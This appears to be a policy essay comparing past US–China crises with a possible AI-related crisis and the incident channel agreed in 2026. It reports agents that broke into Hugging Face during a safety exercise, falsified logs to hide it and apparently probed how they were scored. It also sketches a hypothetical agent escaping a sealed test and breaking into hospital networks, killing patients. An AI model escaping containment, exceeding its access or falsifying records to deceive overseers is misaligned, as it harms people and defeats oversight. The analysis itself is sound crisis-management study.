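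A researcher can avoid some of this by choosing a definition first and then collecting every case that meets it. The International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises around the world since 1918, works this way. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the project's histories of 471 crises, which scholars found by searching news archives and consulting regional experts. Douglass and colleagues still conclude that the dates on which crises start and stop are arbitrary, and those dates determine whether 1995–96 is one crisis or two. Most of the 471 crises involved other pairs of countries, so the larger sample is less similar to the US–China cases.

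These fractions come from too few crises to serve as forecasts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one war in seven crises is consistent with a risk of war per crisis anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 58 per cent, and no wars in three crises is consistent with a risk of up to about 71 per cent. These ranges also assume that the crises were independent and that the underlying risk stayed the same, and neither is true. The Korean War changed how American officials behaved over Vietnam, and China had no nuclear weapons in 1950 but has hundreds now.

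Swaine gives no rate, but he judges that none of the nine crises, apart from the approach to the Korean War, seems to have carried a high likelihood of major war between the two countries. He thinks leaders avoided extreme ultimatums tied to clear signals of major escalation, or set and respected limits, some of them tacit.

This is convincing for the crises since 1995, but less so for the 1950s. Swaine himself calls the American nuclear threats of that decade a dangerous gambit, and Eisenhower had privately agreed in 1955 that defending Jinmen and Mazu would require nuclear weapons. War was unlikely mainly because the PLA was not about to land, but American leaders did not know that. Fairly low risks can also add up. If each of the six crises that ended without war had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all six would have been only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

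### Should the older and milder cases count?

A critic could say that the four added cases don't improve the list. In the 1950s Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, China had no nuclear weapons, and many American officials thought its leaders were fanatics. Beijing has also had decades to learn, and *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, a Chinese analyst's survey of the period since 1949, argues that China has steadily refined its crisis management.

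The objection to counting 2022 as a crisis is that there was little danger of war. In the week of the visit, analysts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) wrote that media speculation had contributed to an "alarmist atmosphere". The Chinese edition of the later joint study, SIIS's *关于中美信号释放与“行动—反应”的研究*, says that experts disagree about whether to call the episode a crisis.

Each objection is reasonable, but applied consistently, they leave only the 1995–96 crisis. One excludes Korea and the first two Taiwan Strait crises as too old. The other excludes 2022 because war was unlikely, but then the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2001 EP-3 collision shouldn't count either. Someone who keeps the three usual cases and rejects the other four is therefore applying the test of danger to 2022 but not to 1999 or 2001.

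The periods also differ less than they appear to. Diplomatic relations make contact easier, but they don't guarantee it. Chinese military leaders ignored American calls in 2022, whereas American and Chinese ambassadors negotiated in Warsaw in 1958, before their countries had diplomatic relations. A more modern government isn't necessarily better informed, either. Political scientist Tyler Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* finds that China is more likely to miscalculate when its security agencies share information poorly with each other or with its leaders. Its examples are crises from 1962, 1969 and 2001, so the problem continued after Mao's death.

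China now has nuclear weapons, which it lacked in the earliest crises, but that does not clearly make those crises too pessimistic a guide to a future one. Although an American president would think much harder before making a threat like those of 1955, a war could now bring nuclear attacks on both countries. Swaine reports that Chinese analysts increasingly expect Washington to use tactical nuclear weapons in a conflict, and he worries that both sides' growing mixture of nuclear and conventional forces will make a crisis less stable.

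In September 2022, Keegan and Churchman (2022) wrote in *Pelosi's “Ironclad Commitment” or “Political Stunt” Leads to Crisis* that tensions had "exploded in ways few anticipated", though they could see the causes in retrospect. Another USIP analysis, published a month after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, called the dangers of unintended escalation "all too real". Shattuck (2026), in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, still describes the visit as the trigger of an international crisis.

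Which cases belong on the list depends on the question. Korea is the only US–China crisis that turned into a full-scale war, so it is essential for studying how that happens, but it is a poor guide to how often it would happen today. The Pelosi visit offers little evidence about the odds of war, but it is probably the best recent evidence on how the two governments misread each other's signals and cut off contact.

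### The Impeccable, the 2020 war scare and the balloon

Three more recent episodes could also go on the list. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, a US Navy surveillance ship, in the South China Sea and nearly collided with it. Swaine treats the near misses as deliberate. Nobody died, and counting the episode would do little more than add another peaceful ending. But it makes the EP-3 collision look less like a freak event. The 2001 settlement brought the American crew home but left open whether the United States could gather intelligence so close to China, and eight years later the two countries confronted each other over the same question.

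The 2020 episode, which Swaine calls the October Surprise Crisis, was different because it began without an incident. Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election, and General Mark Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. The military line worked in this case, but less than two years later Chinese generals stopped returning Milley's calls over the Pelosi visit. Most people learned of the 2020 scare only in September 2021, so there may have been other crises that neither government has disclosed.

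In early 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States. China's foreign ministry expressed regret, blamed the wind and said the balloon was a civilian research craft. In the Atlantic Council's *The balloon drama was a drill*, John Culver, a former CIA analyst, compares this statement to President Bush's expression of regret in 2001, which helped Jiang settle the EP-3 crisis. China's statement did not settle the balloon crisis. Biden had the balloon shot down, and American officials, speaking anonymously, accepted only afterwards that unusual winds might have carried it over the country.

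The balloon incident reversed the roles of 1999 and 2001. A Chinese craft had intruded, Beijing said it was an accident, and Washington had to decide whether to believe it. Like Chinese leaders in the earlier crises, American leaders showed resolve first and were slow to accept the explanation. They had some reason to doubt it, since Beijing had described a surveillance balloon as a civilian research craft. Culver concludes that even a minor incident without deaths or detained crews had become harder to settle than the EP-3 collision.

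Adding all three episodes would lower the share of crises that ended in war from one in seven to one in ten, and the list would then include seven crises since 1979, none of which led to war. This should not be very reassuring, because the *Impeccable* and balloon incidents were unlikely to lead to war, and adding enough incidents of that kind would make any list look safer.

### Testing the standard advice

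The eight principles that Swaine adapted from Johnston need careful testing, because a government that ignores one of them and avoids war may have been lucky. Cases in which someone followed a principle and it did not help are more informative.

The advice to pursue limited objectives fits the seven crises best, and none of them contradicts it. In 1950 the United States set out to unify Korea, and China, once it was winning, tried to drive the UN army off the peninsula. In the other six crises both governments wanted less than that, or settled for less, and there was no war. The causation may partly run the other way, since leaders who fear a war have reason to reduce their aims, as Mao did over Jinmen in 1958.

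The warning against turning a dispute into a public matter of principle also holds up, though less firmly. Mao could leave Jinmen to Chiang partly because he had never promised to take it. Bush and Jiang made the EP-3 crisis harder to settle by making public demands of each other. But governments have often ignored this advice without bad consequences. And Beijing treats Taiwan as a matter of principle before any crisis starts, so the advice can affect how Chinese leaders talk about Taiwan but not how much they care about it.

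The crises seem to support thinking ahead about unintended consequences. Mao's shelling in 1954 hastened the treaty he wanted to prevent, and the American carriers sent in 1996 gave China a reason to arm. But leaders usually believe they have thought ahead. Acheson had considered how China would see the advance into North Korea, and he confidently misjudged it.

The principle on military moves combines several pieces of advice, some better supported than others. The advice on civilian control and flexibility looks sound. In 1958 Eisenhower kept the decision on nuclear weapons for himself. In 1950, by contrast, divisions among Truman's advisers distracted him from what the political scientist Allen Whiting, quoted by Swaine, called "the problem of managing MacArthur". The PLA may have had too little flexibility in 1996. American participants at a 2004 conference in Beijing said that Chinese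 leaders apparently never re-examined the plan for the exercises after approving it.

Slow escalation did not help in 1950. China attacked, stopped for more than two weeks and attacked again, and MacArthur used the pause to prepare another offensive. Peng Dehuai wanted to look weak, so the pause was hardly an attempt to give the other side time to think. But the American analyst Abram Shulsky, whose work Swaine summarises, sees a wider pattern in which China's opponents take its pauses as proof that their own toughness is working. Shulsky concludes that the United States has to escalate dramatically to deter Beijing. Chinese scholars reject that conclusion, and the tacit limits of 1958 are good evidence against it.

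Self-restraint has the same weakness. When China did not intervene in September or early October 1950, the CIA became more confident that it never would, and Washington's mild response in 1995 seems to have encouraged the PLA to go further the next spring. Restraint can also be misread. In one simulation that Swaine describes, the American players moved an aircraft carrier away from the centre of a crisis to calm things down. To their complete surprise, the Chinese players saw this as an escalation, because the carrier was now beyond the range of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still reach the fight. The postponed missile test of 2022 was a milder failure, since the Chinese interviewees did not recognise it as a signal.

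The advice to avoid ultimatums and leave the other side a way to back down worked well in 2001, when both governments wanted the crisis over, but it failed in 1950. American officials understood from Zhou's warning that they could keep China out by sending only South Korean troops north, but they thought they were winning and saw no need for a way out. Vietnam complicates the advice further, because China again told Washington what would happen if it went too far, and this time the threat helped to prevent a war between China and the United States. A clear threat can evidently be useful if the other side believes it and can comply without giving up much.

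Direct channels are worth having, but the wider record suggests expecting less of them. A direct line in 1950 would have removed the doubts about Panikkar as a messenger without making Zhou's threat more believable. In 1996 the two governments did talk directly, yet Swaine reports that American officials thought the Chinese were reciting memorised talking points and could not be sure their own messages were reaching China's top leaders. Biden and Xi spoke before the Pelosi visit without making themselves clear, and Beijing cut military contacts afterwards as a penalty. An earlier SIIS study of the Biden administration's first ten weeks concluded that each side had missed or misread many of the other's signals. Some attempts to ease tension had looked like provocations, so signalling may sometimes have made a crisis more likely.

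The remaining principle is to divide a large dispute into smaller ones. The two governments did this when they got the EP-3's crew home before agreeing about the aircraft, and in 1955 when they agreed to let stranded civilians leave while deadlocked over Taiwan. In 2022 Beijing did the reverse and tied climate change, drug enforcement and maritime safety to a dispute over Taiwan. Both governments must be willing to divide a dispute, and Beijing saw the links between these issues as leverage.

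## What the wider record implies for containing an AI-related crisis

### The channel agreed in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for emergencies. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) and hackers who don't work for a government.

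Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, describes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term AI. The difference in wording matters only if either government stops treating the terms as synonyms. Many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, and an official who read it that way could decide that the channel did not cover a malfunction in a hospital's scheduling software.

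The announcement left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A runaway military drone could plausibly fall under either arrangement, so officials will have to decide which one to use.

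Bessent gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, but the news afterwards was about broader principles. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

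VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that second understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account is more cautious. As summarized in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, the ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. It is safer to treat the understanding as something the Americans say Xi agreed to than as a joint rule.

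Bessent leads on relations with China and built the AI dialogue with He, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two men also negotiate tariffs. Their dual role may protect the AI channel from disputes between the two militaries, but it also links the channel to a trade truce that The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports will run only until 10 January 2027.

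### What would count as an incident

Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested two thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or heavy economic losses, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Triolo's threshold would lead to earlier and more frequent warnings, many of them about trivial incidents, while Chan's might not lead to a warning until people had been hurt.

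Incidents in 2026 show why the choice of threshold matters. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both incidents would clearly meet Triolo's threshold, but Chan's might exclude the Australian breach if it harmed no patients.

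Working out who was responsible also took time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was being scored. A security official who saw only the break-in would have been unlikely to guess that aim.

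Triolo therefore argues that both governments first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other. Without those domestic rules, Washington could learn of an incident from Beijing or the press. He also thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but that does not establish when a company must notify the government.

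### A hospital network goes down

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Saturday night in what it believes is a sealed environment. The agent gets out and breaks into a network that connects nine hospitals in a Chinese city. It locks the staff out of patient records and the software that controls drug pumps. By morning four patients have died.

For the first several hours, nobody knows that this is a US–China crisis. The hospitals' technicians see what looks like ransomware, but there is no ransom note. City officials should report it to Beijing, but they have reason to wait until they can show that it wasn't their fault. In California, an engineer notices odd traffic on Sunday and spends the afternoon working out whether it comes from the test. The three usual cases don't help here because it was obvious who owned the bomb, the missiles and the aircraft.

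By Sunday night the company has told the White House that its agent is probably to blame, and the usual cases become useful. The lesson of the 1999 embassy bombing is to apologise early and leave out anything that sounds like a defence. Bill Clinton and Madeleine Albright weakened their apologies by also justifying the air campaign. A message about the hospitals should therefore not mention the benefits of American AI. It should be specific, say which parts are still guesses, and come through the ambassador as well as the new channel.

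Beijing may not answer for a day or more. The EP-3 collision suggests that Washington should not take the delay as a sign of hostility, and should hold off on a call between the presidents. A short holding reply from Beijing would help both sides.

By Tuesday Beijing probably has a list of demands, as it did in 1999 and 2001. This time it might ask the company to shut down all its agents. The obvious move is to separate the urgent matter from the rest, as the negotiators did with the EP-3's crew. The company helps to restore the hospitals, the American ambassador says the United States is very sorry for the deaths, and both sides leave the questions of fault and compensation for later.

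If an American company's AI agent broke Chinese hospital networks, leaving the cause unresolved would work less well than it did in 2001. The American crew could fly home without anybody agreeing on why the aircraft had collided, but the hospitals couldn't safely reconnect until someone knew how the agent got in and whether copies of it remained. Washington would have to hand over technical details within days, and the company's lawyers would object. A Chinese engineer would also hesitate to install an American repair program on a network that an American program had just broken. The most useful help would be information that the engineer could check alone, such as the internet addresses the agent used.

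If all this goes well, the crisis ends within a week or two. Many people in China will still think the attack was deliberate, as they did after Belgrade.

### What the added cases change

A crisis message has to be believed as well as delivered clearly and in time, which the usual cases tend to obscure. In 1950 American officials received Zhou Enlai's warning quickly and understood it, but they did not believe it. Washington's message about the hospitals has the same weakness, because a government would also say "our agent did this, but we did not order it" after a deliberate attack. Zhou's warning over Vietnam was more credible in 1965 partly because China had carried out its earlier threat. A similar record is harder to build for accidents, but possible. If American officials had used the channel to report a dozen minor break-ins over the previous year, including some that Beijing would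 never have discovered, Beijing would find the thirteenth report easier to believe.

Logs would help too, but the Hugging Face agents falsified theirs, so Beijing would want records that the agent could not have altered, such as those from the companies that carried its traffic. Some of those companies would be Chinese.

The 1954–55 crisis is relevant if one side responds to the hospital attack with threats. Beijing might warn that it will disable American data centres if such an attack happens again, or Washington, annoyed by Beijing's demands, might point out how easily it could do the same to Chinese ones. The nuclear threats of March 1955 probably gave Mao a good argument for continuing to fund China's bomb programme, though they did not start it. Threats after the hospital attack would give each government a similar argument for building more AI and allowing less outside scrutiny of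 it. A milder version of this reaction is already visible in the dispute over chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy, because they are building up their own supply. However, export controls are much milder than nuclear threats, and Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, much as it probably wanted its own bomb.

Both governments might also want to agree, formally or not, on what is off limits. The tacit limits of 1958 worked because a gunner could see whether a ship had entered the harbour, and an American captain could see where the shells fell. A promise to keep AI agents out of hospitals can't be checked this way. The Chinese government can see that an agent has got in, but it can't see how many others stayed away or whether that one had disobeyed its developer. The 1958 limits also depended on gunners who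 followed Mao's orders. A company that has lost control of an agent can't guarantee that the agent will obey, even if its government wants to keep the agreement.

The Shenzhen understanding would also be hard to verify, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether a human approved an attack or merely failed to stop it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

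The 2022 case raises the possibility that nobody in Beijing would answer a warning call. Suppose that two weeks before the hospital attack Washington had announced a large arms sale to Taiwan, and Beijing had suspended the AI dialogue in protest, as it halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. The American duty officer would then be calling a line that Beijing had closed over Taiwan. Chinese leaders could still learn of the warning through the embassy, since diplomats kept talking in August 2022. But an ambassador is a poor substitute for a technician when someone has to pass on a list of addresses at night.

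The crisis would be harder to contain if the roles were reversed. If a Chinese AI agent killed patients in Ohio, an American president would be under pressure to respond to a Chinese mistake that had killed Americans. None of the seven crises involved such a mistake. The nearest precedent is the 2023 balloon, which Washington shot down before it took seriously the explanation that the flight was an accident. Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, and many Americans would at first assume that the hospitals were another target of such attacks.

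### Which past cases fit which AI-related crisis

| Kind of AI-related crisis | Closest cases | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | EP-3, 2001; Belgrade, 1999 | Everyone knew whose aircraft and bombs they were, and the damage was over at once. An agent may be anonymous and still running. |
| Deliberate AI-enabled attack | Taiwan Strait, 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 | China wanted the other side to see its shells and missiles. An attacker may hide a cyber operation or blame an accident. |
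| Alarm at a rival's progress | Korea, 1950; the bomb decision of 1955; the war scare of 2020 | None began with fear of a lasting technical lead, and no visible line marks where the rival has stopped. |

The first match is the best, because the two governments have twice had to persuade each other that a fatal event was an accident. Even so, it overstates the prospects for containing an AI-related crisis, because Washington was the side under pressure to apologise both times and one of the accidents happened in Europe.

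For a deliberate attack, the older Taiwan crises are useful mainly for showing how each side learns what the other will fight for. In 1958 Mao could raise the pressure in small steps and watch the response, since the other side could hardly fail to recognize shelling as an attack. A government that secretly disables a satellite can do the same only if the victim works out who did it. If the victim blames a software fault, the attacker may conclude that the victim will tolerate attacks on its satellites, when the victim does not know there was one.

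### Alarm at the other side's progress

The record offers the least guidance on the crisis some writers on AI fear most. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argue in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the pursuit of very advanced AI could cause instability whether or not anyone achieves it. They think governments' beliefs about the technology, and about the advantage of getting it first, could matter as much as the technology itself.

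On Thomas Christensen's reading, Mao wanted to fight soon in 1950 because he expected the threat from an American army in North Korea to last. A leader who expects a rival's AI lead to last would reason in the same way, and would find a promise of good behaviour just as unconvincing. In 1950, however, Washington could have stopped at the 38th parallel, and Chinese scouts could have confirmed that it had. If an American president promised to stop at a certain level of AI capability, Chinese officials would struggle to confirm it, because even the engineers find capability hard to measure and the officials can't enter the buildings where the work is done.

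General Mark Milley calmed the war scare of 2020 with a phone call, but that kind of reassurance would be harder to give in an AI-related crisis. Milley could truthfully say that no attack was coming, and events proved him right within weeks. Nobody can prove in a few weeks that a new AI model will not give its owner a decisive advantage, and even the owner may not know whether it will.

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to dominating AI, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by striking data centres. They think this prospect could deter a reckless race. The 1955 episode suggests a drawback. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to scatter and hide its data centres,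 and its rival will then know less about its progress and have more reason for alarm. This argument rests on one case, and a nuclear programme that took almost ten years is an uncertain guide to software that changes in months.

How alarmed Beijing would be also depends on the size of the US lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He was explaining why cooperation is difficult, but this belief may also be a reason for calm, since a government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to start a fight now. The danger would come if one side suddenly stopped believing it could catch up.

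The public descriptions of the incident channel don't cover a crisis caused by a rival's success, since that isn't an incident. The wider dialogue is a better place to address it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for the talks was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. If each side learned what lead the other would regard as intolerable, it would have the kind of knowledge that Washington lacked in 1950 about what China would tolerate near the Yalu.

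### Less time to think

AI could also change a crisis it did not cause. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations.

Several of the earlier crises ended peacefully because someone was able to wait, as Dwight Eisenhower did before the Bandung conference in 1955. Faster systems would strengthen the temptation to move first, which the Quincy Institute's manual already warns about. Leaders in Beijing would not necessarily reply any faster, because they would still have to agree on who was to blame. If PLA units could act within seconds while their leaders needed a day, silence from Beijing would be more dangerous than it was in 2001.

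Advice from AI systems is a separate problem. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS, tested seven language models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation, and they tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Newer systems have since replaced all seven, so the specific results are out of date, but the method is still worth using because a president whose staff rely on such a system should know its biases. The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows that a system can also mislead its users about plain facts, and that a second human check can still catch the mistake if there is time.

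### Software is not territory

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the comparison is a poor one. Most of the seven crises concerned land, water or airspace, and the parties knew where the forces were and whom they belonged to. An AI agent carries no national markings. It may have passed through servers in six countries, a criminal may have stolen it, and it may have been pursuing a goal that no human gave it. On this view, the Prueher letter is the wrong precedent to consult after a hospital attack.

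The best reason to apply these cases to an AI-related crisis is that they are evidence about how the two governments behave, and the same governments will handle the next crisis. Chinese officials will still need time to agree on a position, and American officials will still have trouble telling a warning from a bluff. Uncertainty about intent was already central to both the Belgrade bombing and the war scare of 2020.

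This reply is convincing about intent but not about origin, because the two governments never had to find out who had acted in any of the seven crises. So the sceptic is right about the first hours of the hospital case, when the record offers almost no guidance and the investigations of the 2026 incidents are more useful. The older cases become relevant once both governments know whose agent it was and are arguing about why it acted.

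A dispute over a hospital network might even be easier to settle than one over territory, because neither government has to give up land or a claim to it. An apology and a repair may be enough, as they nearly were in 1999 and 2001. This advantage would shrink if the hospitals were in Taiwan or the agent came from a company there.

### Questions for the people designing the channel

The table lists the questions the cases raise. A question is based on evidence if the same difficulty has already come up between the two governments or in an AI incident, and on analogy if the difficulty arose in a different setting and might not carry over.

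| Question | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers on a Sunday, and may they confirm receipt before the leadership has agreed on a position? | The embassy's unanswered calls in April 2001 | Evidence |
| Will the line stay open when one side suspends other contacts? | The cancelled military talks and unreturned calls of August 2022 | Evidence |
| How soon must a company tell its own government? | OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack | Evidence, from one incident |
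| Should the trigger be unauthorised access or serious harm? | The break-ins of 2026 show that access can come without obvious harm | Evidence that the choice matters, but not which is better |
| What can the receiving side check for itself? | American disbelief in 1950, and belief in 1965 | Analogy |
| Can one side warn about an agent that belongs to a criminal group or a third country? | Washington's efforts to restrain Chiang in the 1950s | Analogy |
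| Is there any limit on agents that the other side could see being kept? | The three-mile line of 1958 | Analogy, and a weak one |
| Where should a government raise alarm about the other's progress? | Korea, and the phone call of 2020 | Analogy, the weakest |

The two governments could answer the first two questions now, without agreeing on anything about AI. Each could name a duty office and state in writing that it will not suspend the line for political reasons. Beijing might break such a promise, but it would have to do so openly, and refusing a call about a hospital would cause it some embarrassment.

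Choosing what should trigger a notice is harder. A low threshold would keep the two offices in regular contact, so each would learn how the other writes, how fast it replies and how often it is wrong. They get little such practice from the military hotline, which the two sides have hardly used since they agreed to reopen it. The objection is that every notice reveals a weakness. An American company will not want Beijing to know how its agent escaped, and Chinese officials may suspect that a request for details about a hospital's network is spying. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. For minor incidents, a notice could give only the time, the systems affected and how to block the agent, without explaining how the model works.
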